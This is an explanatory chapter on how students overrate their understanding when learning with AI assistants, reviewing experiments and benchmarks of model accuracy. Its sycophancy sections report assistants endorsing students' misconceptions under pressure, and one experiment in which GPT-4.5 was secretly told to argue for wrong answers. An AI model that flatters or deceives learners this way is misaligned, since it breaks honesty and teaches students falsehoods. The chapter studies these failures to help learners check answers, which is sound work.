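People cannot inspect their own memory to see how much of a chapter they have learned, so they estimate it from cues such as how easily they read the page and how familiar its terms look. A well-written explanation strengthens these cues even for a reader who could not give the explanation herself. A student who asks an assistant about every line she doesn't follow may therefore finish a chapter sure that she understands the subject. She may be right, but if she rates her understanding higher than an unaided test or explanation would justify, she has an illusion of understanding.

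### The cues people use

The statistics student who asked ChatGPT why the sample variance divides by n − 1 had several reasons to think she understood the answer.

| Cue | What she noticed | Why it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The reply was easy to read | The assistant had made it easy |
| Familiarity | "Degrees of freedom" no longer looked strange | She could recognise the term without being able to explain it |
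| Answer in view | Each step followed from the one above | The steps won't be on the screen in the exam |
| Agreement | The assistant said yes to her follow-up question | She had asked about only one step |

None of these cues pointed to the gap in the explanation, which never said why n − 1 is the right correction.

How easily a text reads is often a reasonable guide to how well the reader understands it. People read faster about things they know, so a student who gets through one chapter easily and struggles with the next probably knows more about the first. Ease is a poor guide when it comes from the way the text is written. If the student asks for a simpler version of the hard chapter, it will be easier for her to read, but it will also be easier for someone who knows less than she does.

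Having the answer in view can mislead people about how well they have learned even very simple material. Kobler and colleagues cite Koriat and Bjork (2005), who found strong overconfidence when material felt easy to process. This happens partly because people study with the answer visible and are tested without it. Someone learning the word pair "fruit – papaya" sees both words, and the link between them is obvious. On the test she sees only "fruit", and apples and bananas come to mind first. Similarly, a worked solution can seem obvious to a student who couldn't produce it on her own.

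People misjudged their own understanding long before chatbots existed. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experiment on teaching videos, cites earlier research showing that learners overestimate what they have learned more often than not. Readers are also usually poor at telling which of several texts they understood best, so their sense of having understood a text is a weak guide to what to reread.

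### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are especially likely to overrate their knowledge of how things work. In the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002), described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things worked, and rated their understanding lower afterwards than before. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

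People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One likely reason is that people find out at once whether they can name the capital of Peru, but they can know half of an explanation without noticing that the rest is missing. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) again found that people overestimate their understanding of devices, in three studies with 607 people in total.

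People may also confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a chemistry student might ask what a catalyst does and read that it speeds up a reaction without being used up. That is correct, and she may now feel that she understands catalysts, but the exam may ask why the reaction goes faster.

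Another possible cause is that people treat what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI as something they know, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) lists this among several proposed causes and says that psychologists have not settled how the illusion works.

### How large the illusion is

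Researchers usually measure the illusion by how far people's ratings of their own understanding fall after they try to explain something, but this can overstate it. People tend to rate themselves higher the first time they answer a question than the second, even if nothing happens in between. Some may also take the repeated question as a hint that their first rating was too high. In two of their three experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore included a group that explained nothing, and they still found that explaining lowered ratings.

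But the ratings also fell for things that people had not explained. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also lowered their ratings of how much they knew about how snow forms. If ratings fell only because people discovered gaps in their knowledge of zips, their ratings for snow should not have changed.

Meyers's later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, found that people do not always overestimate their understanding. They overestimated how well they understood the plots of familiar films, contrary to the earlier research, but not how well they understood common procedures. When Meyers added common procedures to a design that had previously produced the illusion, people showed no illusion for any of the items. Perhaps they used the scale differently once the items included things they really could do.

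The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their understanding of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. To test the first effect, Meyers had ChatGPT score the quality of people's explanations. People's ratings of their own understanding fell more if their explanations were worse than their first rating implied, but only for the things they had explained. At least part of the fall therefore reflects real overestimation. The size of the fall depends heavily on the study's design, so ratings alone cannot show how much people overestimated their understanding.

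### Effort and the feeling of learning

People also judge how much they are learning by how much effort it takes, and they can misread that effort. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) compared university physics classes in which students worked on problems with polished lectures on the same material. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. This may be because working on a problem shows students what they can't do, while a good lecture gives them no chance to find out. The people who studied different painters' work in mixed order made a similar mistake.

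Kobler and colleagues argue that students may therefore highly rate the features of an assistant that reduce useful effort. The English pupils who preferred the chatbot to taking notes may be an example. If they are right, a student may choose badly by picking the assistant that leaves her feeling best informed.

Hard work does not always feel like failure, though. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, published in November 2026, Asher, Cao and Carvalho had 400 American adults practise writing equations for problems about fences, such as one around a rectangular play yard with a gate. After each attempt, people saw only the answer, a general explanation or an explanation of their own mistake, or chatted with a tutor that asked them questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the explanations and acted as the tutor.

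The tutored group spent 13 minutes practising, about twice as long as the others. They still reported less frustration than the people who read explanations, and they rated the session 0.52 SD higher for how well it had prepared them. They were partly right to feel better prepared, since they scored 0.24 SD higher on questions like the ones they had practised, but no higher on other questions. They had corrected 64% of their mistakes with the tutor's help, so most of their extra effort ended in success, which may be why it felt like learning.

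On average, the three groups that had an explanation or a tutor felt 0.33 SD better prepared for the test than the group that saw only the bare answer, but did not score significantly higher. This is weak evidence that reading an explanation creates an illusion of understanding, because the tutored group accounts for about half of the difference in confidence. The published figures imply that people who only read an explanation felt about 0.16 SD better prepared than the bare-answer group and scored about 0.11 SD higher on questions like the practised ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

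People who read explanations rated their feedback as more helpful, by about a third of a standard deviation. They seem to have liked the explanations without becoming much more confident about the test. The groups each practised for about seven minutes, so practice time does not complicate the comparison, but the test followed almost immediately.

### The same text from a chatbot

The most direct test of whether assistants add to the illusion gave people the same explanations either through a chatbot or as plain text. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) asked 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work. They had used ChatGPT-4.5 to prepare a detailed text on each question. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts. A second group read the same texts on a screen without knowing where they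 came from, and a third group read nothing.

The students then rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations, and rated those too. Ratings generally fell, and they fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than in the group that read the same texts and 0.90 points more than in the group that read nothing.

Subtracting one figure from the other gives a rough idea of where the illusion came from. Reading the text added about 0.36 points to the fall, and getting it from a chatbot added another 0.54. Both numbers are imprecise because each group had only about 34 students. The effect of the chatbot could be anywhere from almost nothing to a full point.

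A larger fall in ratings can come from a higher first rating or a lower second one. The chatbot group probably had good reason to give low second ratings. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on what appears to be the same experiment, they wrote less accurate explanations than students who had read the same texts directly. Ratings fell more in the group with the poorer explanations, so students seem to have learned something about what they knew by writing them.

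It is harder to say why the chatbot group did worse with identical information. They may have read less carefully, since people are used to skimming chat replies, or felt they could always ask again. They also knew they were using ChatGPT, while the other readers did not know where their texts came from, so their beliefs about the source may have affected the result. Aslanov and Felmer's poster does not report whether the groups spent equal time reading.

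The chatbot in this experiment also returned fixed texts, so students could not get explanations that fitted their own questions, which is one of the main things an assistant offers. An ordinary conversation might produce a smaller illusion of understanding, because the student learns more, or a larger one, because the replies feel more convincing.

### Judging work done with ChatGPT

Other researchers have asked people to judge the work they did with an assistant. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) open beside them, and had to send it at least one message per question. On average, they thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but the actual average was 13.

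The first study had no group without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared their participants with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study and scored 9.5 on average. For a second study, they recruited their own group without AI and offered all participants a small bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

| Group | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
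|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, which is the better test, people overestimated their scores by almost exactly the same amount with and without AI. The summary from Aalto University, the lead researcher's own institution, therefore has a misleading title, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that the researchers suggest fluent explanations make people think they have processed a problem more deeply than they have. This may happen, but it cannot explain the average overestimate, because people who received no explanations overestimated just as much.

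People using ChatGPT were also about as good at telling which of their answers were right as people working without it. Given one question a person had got right and one they had got wrong, their confidence ratings put the two in the correct order about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it. Guessing would give 50%, so both groups did better than chance, but not by much (gamma was a little over 0.2 for each). The ChatGPT group took about 52 minutes and the other group 25, but the ChatGPT group were no better at judging their answers.

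Without AI, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants overestimated their scores far more than the highest-scoring quarter did, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the gap between the quarters was about half as large relative to the spread of scores, and Fernandes and colleagues no longer found the effect in their statistical model. This may be because many participants submitted much the same answers. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in questions and accepting the replies.

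This experiment measured how people judged their joint work with ChatGPT, not their own understanding. Two other questions from the first study come closer to measuring how people judged their own understanding. Before starting, participants guessed that they would get 11.6 questions right without AI, and after working through all 20 questions with ChatGPT, they still guessed 11.6. That was probably too high, since people without AI scored about 9.5, but using ChatGPT had not raised their opinion of their own ability.

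Afterwards, participants thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 questions right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. If most of them were handing in its answers, their overestimate of the joint score may largely have been an overestimate of the tool. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their joint scores slightly more.

In another experiment with LSAT questions, people's impressions matched their results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI model's answers. People who saw the answer with an explanation written by the model rated this format the clearest and felt they understood best, and they got 72.5% of the questions right. Those who saw only the answer got 48.5%, and the model alone got 60%. But the experiment didn't test people without the AI's help, and even with the explanation, they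 corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

### When learners do not feel that they know more

Contractor and Reyes's experiment is evidence that assistants do not generally inflate people's sense of their own knowledge. Some students read ChatGPT's explanations of a new topic for half an hour, while others studied without AI. Self-rated knowledge rose from 1.6 to 4.8 out of 10 among students without AI, and by almost the same amount among those with AI, who ended up 0.1 points lower. The AI group did not feel more skilled or effective at the task either. Since they did better on the test, any overconfidence must have been greater among the students without AI.

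Everyone had to write an essay, which may have helped, because even students who had used ChatGPT for explanations usually had to do something with them. Most students at the college had also used AI before, and may have learned not to mistake its help for their own knowledge. The rating was a single number on a scale from knowing nothing to being an expert, which is too coarse to show small changes in confidence.

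In the Turkish mathematics experiment, students who practised with plain GPT-4 learned less than their classmates but did not think they had. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more than their classmates but also did not think they had. In both cases, AI changed how much students learned but hardly changed their own judgement of it. This suggests that students may not notice how an assistant affects their learning, which is a different problem from assistants making everyone overconfident. Not noticing is still harmful, because a student whose way of using ChatGPT is failing gets no warning.

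Findings on how much people feel they learn from AI assistants are mixed. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who researched a topic with ChatGPT felt they had learned less than people who used Google, and they were probably right. But *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that people who used a standard assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. The tasks and measures vary too much to estimate the average effect reliably.

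Researchers also rarely collect the data that would settle the question. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, the review that found only one study measuring accuracy, shows that two thirds of the 56 studies published after ChatGPT's release relied entirely on learners' self-reports. Only five both included a comparison without AI and recorded how learners worked. Self-reports are particularly bad at detecting an illusion of understanding, because someone who has it will sincerely report that they understand.

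### What an assistant adds

Much of the illusion does not depend on AI. Textbooks, videos and good lecturers can all make a subject look easier than it is. A student can feel ready for an exam too soon after reading a clear textbook chapter, much as they can after a clear conversation with Claude. Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their knowledge of zips even before reading anything about them.

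An assistant can change how long a student stays confused. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) argues that instant, fluent answers weaken the signals of difficulty that normally make people check their understanding. A student who gets stuck on a textbook page knows that she is stuck. With an assistant, she can ask for new versions until nothing seems hard. By then she may have understood the point, or the latest version may have left out the difficult part, and the text would feel easy to read in either case. This account is plausible, but the experiments so far do not test it directly, and Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that using an assistant does not always raise confidence.

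The chat itself may add to the illusion, but this is less certain. Aslanov and Felmer's result supports the idea, but it comes from one small experiment with a scripted chatbot, and the difference between the two groups that received the same text was only moderately clear.

An assistant can also hide a student's weaknesses by doing the work, as the experiments with fractions suggested. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that finished work used to be a reasonable guide to competence because a novice could not produce an expert's answer. Now a novice can do so with ChatGPT, and may take a good homework mark as a sign of progress.

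For students, this third problem is probably the most serious. A clear explanation misleads only readers who judge their understanding by how the explanation felt, and homework could once correct that mistake. If the assistant also does the homework, students may not find out what they don't know until the exam.

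## Wrong explanations and assistants that agree too easily

A student may also find out during an exam that something she learned from an assistant was false. The assistant may have explained a point wrongly, when she had little knowledge to check the explanation against. Or it may have agreed with a mistaken idea she suggested. Mistaken agreement is harder to suspect, because it is the answer she was hoping for.

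### How often assistants get course material wrong

The best models of 2026 rarely make mistakes on standard course problems. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems from introductory statics, the study of forces on structures that don't move. Each problem showed a truss, a framework of straight bars like those in a roof or bridge, and asked, for example, how much force one bar carries. GPT-6 Astra solved 97% of them, and five other models solved more than 90%. In an earlier evaluation that the paper cites, GPT-4 answered 14% of a set of statics questions correctly.

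Accuracy still varies widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the truss problems, while GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model of the same generation, solved 64.5%. Students may not know which model their app uses.

Results in other subjects are similar. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) found that models could do nearly all of a course's Python assignments. Earlier models did worse on medium and hard game theory questions, but stronger ones have narrowed the gap. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors checked 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, and found factual errors in five. One of the five gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2.

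Models do worse when a problem looks familiar but isn't. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on probability exercises, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones.

One of the harder exercises alters the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a car behind one of three doors and sheep behind the others. The player picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and the player does better by switching. In the altered version, the player wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other, and the host happens to reveal the ordinary one. Several models wrongly advised switching. If the player's door hides the wanted sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary one, but if it hides the car, he does so only half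 the time. The player's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car. A teacher can cause similar mistakes by changing one condition in a well-known exercise.

Diagrams and graphs are another weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted as correct only if they answered each of its four versions correctly on all four tries. Across all models, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, mostly misjudging a position, direction or path, or miscounting objects.

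These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary material, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models had got wrong. More than half of the questions also include an image, so images very likely caused many of the errors. The best models solved nearly all of the truss problems, though, and those also came with drawings. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models from 2025 on electrical and computer engineering, and it also found lower scores in a subject with many figures. The models scored 80% to 87% in subjects with mostly text questions. In electronics, where every question has a figure, Grok 4 scored 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53%, although electronics may also be harder.

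A student who uploads a graph of velocity against time may therefore get sound physics applied to a slope that the assistant misread. Letting the model think for longer may not help much. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of one Gemini 4 model from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones. People did better on the visual questions than on the mathematical ones, so a student can check the assistant's reading by asking it to describe the figure before solving the problem and comparing the description with the page.

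Wrong answers often come without a warning. In Kelly and colleagues' sample of failures, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

### When the assistant approves a mistake

Suppose the statistics student goes back to her notes on sample variance and asks, "so a sample always varies less than its population, right?" She is close, because samples do vary less than their population on average if she divides by n, but a particular sample can vary more. For example, the population 0, 0, 2 has a variance of 8/9, while the sample 0, 2 has a variance of 1.

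If the assistant replies, "Exactly, and that's why we divide by n − 1", it gives the student a good reason for the formula but also confirms a false rule. She may then rely on that rule in a proof or a true-or-false question.

AI tutors sometimes accept wrong explanations in real tutoring sessions. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a computer science student who told an AI tutor that some code copied only the text items from a list, when it actually left the text items out. The tutor judged the explanation conceptually correct, and the student noticed the mistake only when the tutor showed model answers. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots set up by teachers, calls this a missed error and gives the example of a bot that praises a pupil for writing 7 × 8 = 54.

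An assistant may approve a student's mistake because it misses the error, or because of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The student can't tell which from a single reply, but researchers can by checking whether the model's judgement changes when a student pushes for a particular answer.

When the student doesn't push, current models rarely approve wrong work. Apostolakis and colleagues generated student solutions to the truss problems with one planted error each, such as reversed signs in an early equation, and asked the 13 models, "Is my work correct?" By their counts, models called the flawed work correct in only 30 of 2,795 cases, about 1%. The conditions were easy, though, because the errors were clear and the solutions were typed in numbered steps, unlike a photograph of a student's messy handwriting.

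Assistants approve wrong explanations more often when students push them to agree. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) wrote short dialogues in six subjects in which a student states a misconception, the model replies, and the student presses it to agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. The two models yielded to different kinds of pressure.

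| How the student pushes | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defends the idea with advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Says that the notes or the teacher agree | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The true rate could be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the judges disagreed and reread 98 where they agreed. They found sycophancy in ten that both judges had passed. If that share held for all the replies on which the judges agreed, the overall rate would be above 20%. The rate could also be lower in practice, because other models wrote the misconceptions and real students may push less often or less skilfully. The study did not measure learning.

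Suggesting a wrong answer can mislead a model. Avena and colleagues added one to their probability problems in the form "In my opinion the right answer is…". In relative terms, average accuracy fell by 11% when they gave only the answer, by 7% when they added faulty reasoning of their own, and by 34% when the faulty reasoning came from another AI model. A student who asks one assistant to check an explanation pasted from another may therefore get a much less reliable check.

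More capable models seem to resist pressure from students better. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a simulated student's suggestion changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, by as much as 15%, and larger models were affected less. But skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee this resistance. Apostolakis and colleagues gave each model a correct solution from a student who insisted that it was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the second-best solver, confirmed the correct work only 78% of the time. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the correct solutions. Pressure may not have caused all of these rejections, because the researchers didn't ask about the same solutions in neutral words.

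### Whether people notice

Students tend to think they can spot a wrong AI answer. Apostolakis and colleagues report that in a statics course at Boston University in spring 2026, 84% agreed that they could judge whether an AI solution to a mechanics problem was correct. In the physics class that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed, 79% thought that AI could solve introductory problems accurately. Neither survey tested whether the students were right.

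People may not notice that an assistant is always wrong if they can't find out the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

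In one experiment, 128 students were not told the correct answers along the way. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them in 90% of the final conversations, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them in 89%. Students had been least sure of their answers to these final questions, so many might have switched anyway. A later experiment made persuasion harder by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. This table shows how often GPT-4.5 talked students out of that correct answer.

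| First four conversations | Not told the correct answers | Told after each conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right | 38% | 67% |
| Assistant always wrong | 48% | 21% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they also trusted the good one so much that two thirds gave up a correct answer the first time it misled them. This is worrying for people who use assistants that are nearly always right, because the rare mistakes of those assistants may be the most convincing.

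GPT-4.5 was told to persuade and allowed to lie, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary study. An assistant that isn't trying to mislead will often correct a mistake if the student asks about it. Prior knowledge also gave students some protection. In the first conversation of the experiment without feedback, on a question they felt sure about, the assistant changed their minds 88% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood.

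Researchers have also planted errors to help learners notice errors. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, the system secretly made the replies wrong but kept them fluent. The errors that Kumar and colleagues planted in SAT explanations reduced learning, but those explanations were fixed texts, so learners could not question them or receive false approval.

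### A pause before accepting the answer

Asking oneself a few questions before accepting an assistant's answer may help. In a spring 2026 study, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 Chinese undergraduates 24 short tasks in reasoning, reading data and judging claims. Everyone first answered each task alone. One group then gave a final answer without help, and another did so after asking ChatGPT (GPT-5.4). A third group also asked ChatGPT, but before giving a final answer they had to write down their own reason for that answer, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than just fluent wording, and what would make them reject its advice.

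| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Confidence (out of 100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Accepted ChatGPT's advice when it was wrong | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of the tasks in both groups, so the reflection group didn't simply get better advice. They did spend 18 seconds longer on each task, which may account for some of the benefit. The increase in rejected wrong advice shown in the last row could have raised their accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 2.7. Some students must have replaced the wrong advice with another wrong answer, or rejected good advice as well.

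Some of Ren's figures conflict. He reports that in the group without the reflection step, final answers matched ChatGPT's on 59% of tasks. If students accepted wrong advice as often as the table shows, they followed wrong advice on 21% of all tasks and correct advice on 38%. Even if they were right every time they rejected wrong advice, they could have scored at most about 51%, yet Ren reports 72.4%. The effect of the reflection step is plausible, but its size needs confirming. Ren also did not test the students later, so the experiment shows that they made better decisions but not that they learned more.

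### Checks that work, and where they fail

Asking herself questions won't always be enough for a beginner, because she may have no reason of her own to weigh against the assistant's. She then needs to check the claim against something outside the conversation, which the statistics student could do in several ways.

Her textbook probably says that dividing by n underestimates the population variance on average. Her version left out "on average". A textbook is a good check because authors, editors and years of students have gone over it, and it uses the definitions her examiner will use. But she has to find the right passage, and she may read it as confirming what she already believes.

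She can work through a small case by hand, in which she draws a number from the population 0, 0, 2, puts it back and draws again. There are nine equally likely samples.

| Sample | Number of the nine | Variance, dividing by n | Variance, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 2, in either order | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all nine | | 4/9 | 8/9 |

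The second row disproves "always", because 1 is more than the population's 8/9. The last row shows that, on average, dividing by n gives half the true variance and dividing by n − 1 gives exactly the true variance, which the assistant's first explanation left out. If she had stopped after the first row, she would have found a variance of 0, less than 8/9, and felt surer of her mistake. A few examples that fit a general rule don't prove it. In history or literature, there may be no calculation that can test an explanation.

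**Neutral wording.** Third Bit's *Learning*, a set of online lesson notes, recommends asking whether anything is wrong with a statement instead of asking for agreement. This avoids inviting a yes, but a question can also push an assistant to find mistakes that aren't there. In the truss experiment, many models found fault with correct work when the student insisted that there was a mistake. A neutral question, such as "Can a sample have a larger variance than its population?", is better still because it doesn't reveal what the student thinks.

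Third Bit suggests asking the leading and the neutral question in separate sessions and comparing the replies. In a new chat, the model can't see her earlier claims or its own agreement, unless the app has a memory feature that carries them over. If the replies conflict, she knows she needs another source. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model may be wrong both times. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' inconsistency came from questions they got right on some tries and wrong on others, which asking again can reveal. The rest came from questions a model got wrong on every try.

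A second assistant may catch a mistake that the first one repeats, as long as the learner asks it the question without pasting in the first answer. But models often fail on the same questions. In one set of four similar questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. On the Iranian exams, all four models got the same 28 questions wrong in both languages tested. A teacher, a classmate or a published reference is less likely to share an assistant's errors.

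No student will check every reply this way, and doing so would remove most of the reason to use an assistant. The checks matter most for anything she plans to memorise, for interpretations of a figure, and for rules that contain "always" or "never". She can also ask the assistant to criticise a full explanation of her own, though it may again approve too easily.

### Verification learning theory

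Checking an assistant's answers takes time, but it may also help people learn. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes this for people who use an assistant to judge whether evidence supports a claim. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only trial tested trained athletes. The assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A person who copies that verdict gets the right answer, but asking whether the trial studied the right people would also give them practice with a rule they can use on other claims.

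In Trattner's model, people check less when they believe the assistant is reliable. Their belief combines what they have heard about it with what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (k + verdicts seen)

If someone hears that an assistant is right 80% of the time, gives that claim the same weight as ten observed verdicts, and then sees ten correct verdicts in a row, their estimate of its accuracy rises to (10 × 0.8 + 10) ÷ 20 = 90%, and they check less often. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule being learned, even if they get it wrong, while reading an explanation without checking strengthens it only a little. This memory fades over time.

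The model predicts that people who think an assistant sometimes errs will judge claims better months later than people who think it is always right, even if they never see it make a mistake. It also predicts that this advantage will disappear if the task requires checking. For example, a task might ask which change to the trial would alter the verdict, which people can't answer by copying the verdict.

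Trattner supports the theory only with simulations, which show what follows from his assumptions and how much depends on the numbers chosen. He says they are not empirical validation. He also acknowledges that one assumption is doubtful for beginners, because they can learn a lot from reading worked examples. The theory applies only when a correct explanation from another source follows every claim. A student working alone with an assistant gets this only if she checks the textbook afterwards. If she doesn't, Jones and colleagues' results suggest that she may not notice how reliable the assistant is.

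## Checking comprehension with the assistant closed

The statistics student can use a textbook or a small calculation to confirm that the assistant's explanation of n − 1 is right, but this won't show whether she could give it herself next week. To find that out, she has to put away the chat, her notes and the book. She can then write out the argument from memory, give a reason for each step, or solve a problem that differs from the one she studied, and try again some days later. Recalling and explaining also help people learn, so most of the evidence on them comes from research on study methods.

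### Recalling the argument from memory

A student can test her understanding by closing the assistant and writing down, from memory, why the sample variance divides by n − 1. She then opens the chat or the textbook and marks what she left out or got wrong. If she remembers only the phrase "degrees of freedom" and not the argument behind it, she knows what to read again.

Psychologists use the term retrieval practice for learning material by recalling it from memory. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 American undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, and seven minutes to read each. The students then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down everything they could remember of the other, without being told what they had missed. Each student took a final recall test after one of three delays.

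| Final test | Passage read twice | Passage read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading produced better results than recall only on the test five minutes later. After a week, students remembered about as much of a passage they had practiced recalling as they did after two days of a passage they had reread.

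A second experiment compared different mixtures of reading and recalling over four periods, with 180 students studying one passage each. Before the final test, students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to remember the passage in a week.

| Four periods spent | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week | Expected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Reading three times, recalling once | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
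| Reading once, recalling three times | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

The students who only read got through the passage about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it about three times. The readers were the most confident group but remembered the least a week later. A reading period lasted five minutes and a recall period ten, so the group that recalled three times worked for 35 minutes and the readers for 20, which may account for some of the 21-point gap. In the first experiment, which gave both groups equal time, recalling still led by 14 points after a week.

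Remembering facts is different from following an argument. Karpicke and Blunt (2011) ran a test closer to the latter, which they later defended in *Response to Comment on "Retrieval Practice Produces More Learning than Elaborative Studying with Concept Mapping"*. Some students read a science text, wrote down what they remembered, then read and recalled it again. Others spent the same total time drawing a concept map, a diagram of how the ideas connect, with the text in front of them. A week later, both groups answered questions, some of which required combining several ideas from the text. The recall group scored 67% and the concept-map group scored 45%. Students had predicted that recall would work worst of the methods tested.

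In a second experiment, 120 students used recall for one text and concept mapping for another, and 101 of them did better on the text they had recalled. Recall still had the advantage when the final test was to draw a concept map from memory. Mayrhofer et al. (2023) note that O'Day and Karpicke found a virtually identical result in 2021 with the same method, although one of the two also worked on the original study.

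Karpicke and Blunt point out that drawing a concept map from memory would also have been retrieval practice, so the important difference was probably whether the text was open. The same may be true of a conversation with an assistant, since a student can ask good questions for an hour with every answer on the screen and never have to recall one.

Recall misleads most when it comes straight after studying. In the first experiment on the sun and sea otters, among students who had recalled a passage, those tested five minutes later produced 75% of it, while those tested a week later produced only 56%. Recall can also mislead because words are easier to remember than reasons. The statistics student might write that the deviations add to zero, so only n − 1 are free, so we divide by n − 1. That repeats everything the assistant told her, but it isn't a full argument. If the assistant had been wrong,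 perfect recall would reproduce the mistake.

Recognising an answer is a weaker check than recalling it. A student who rereads a chat and thinks "yes, I knew that" hasn't had to recall anything. Recognition also seems to teach less. McDaniel, Roediger and McDermott report in *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* that a first test generally helps later memory more if people have to produce the answer than if they have to pick it out.

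### Explaining why each step holds

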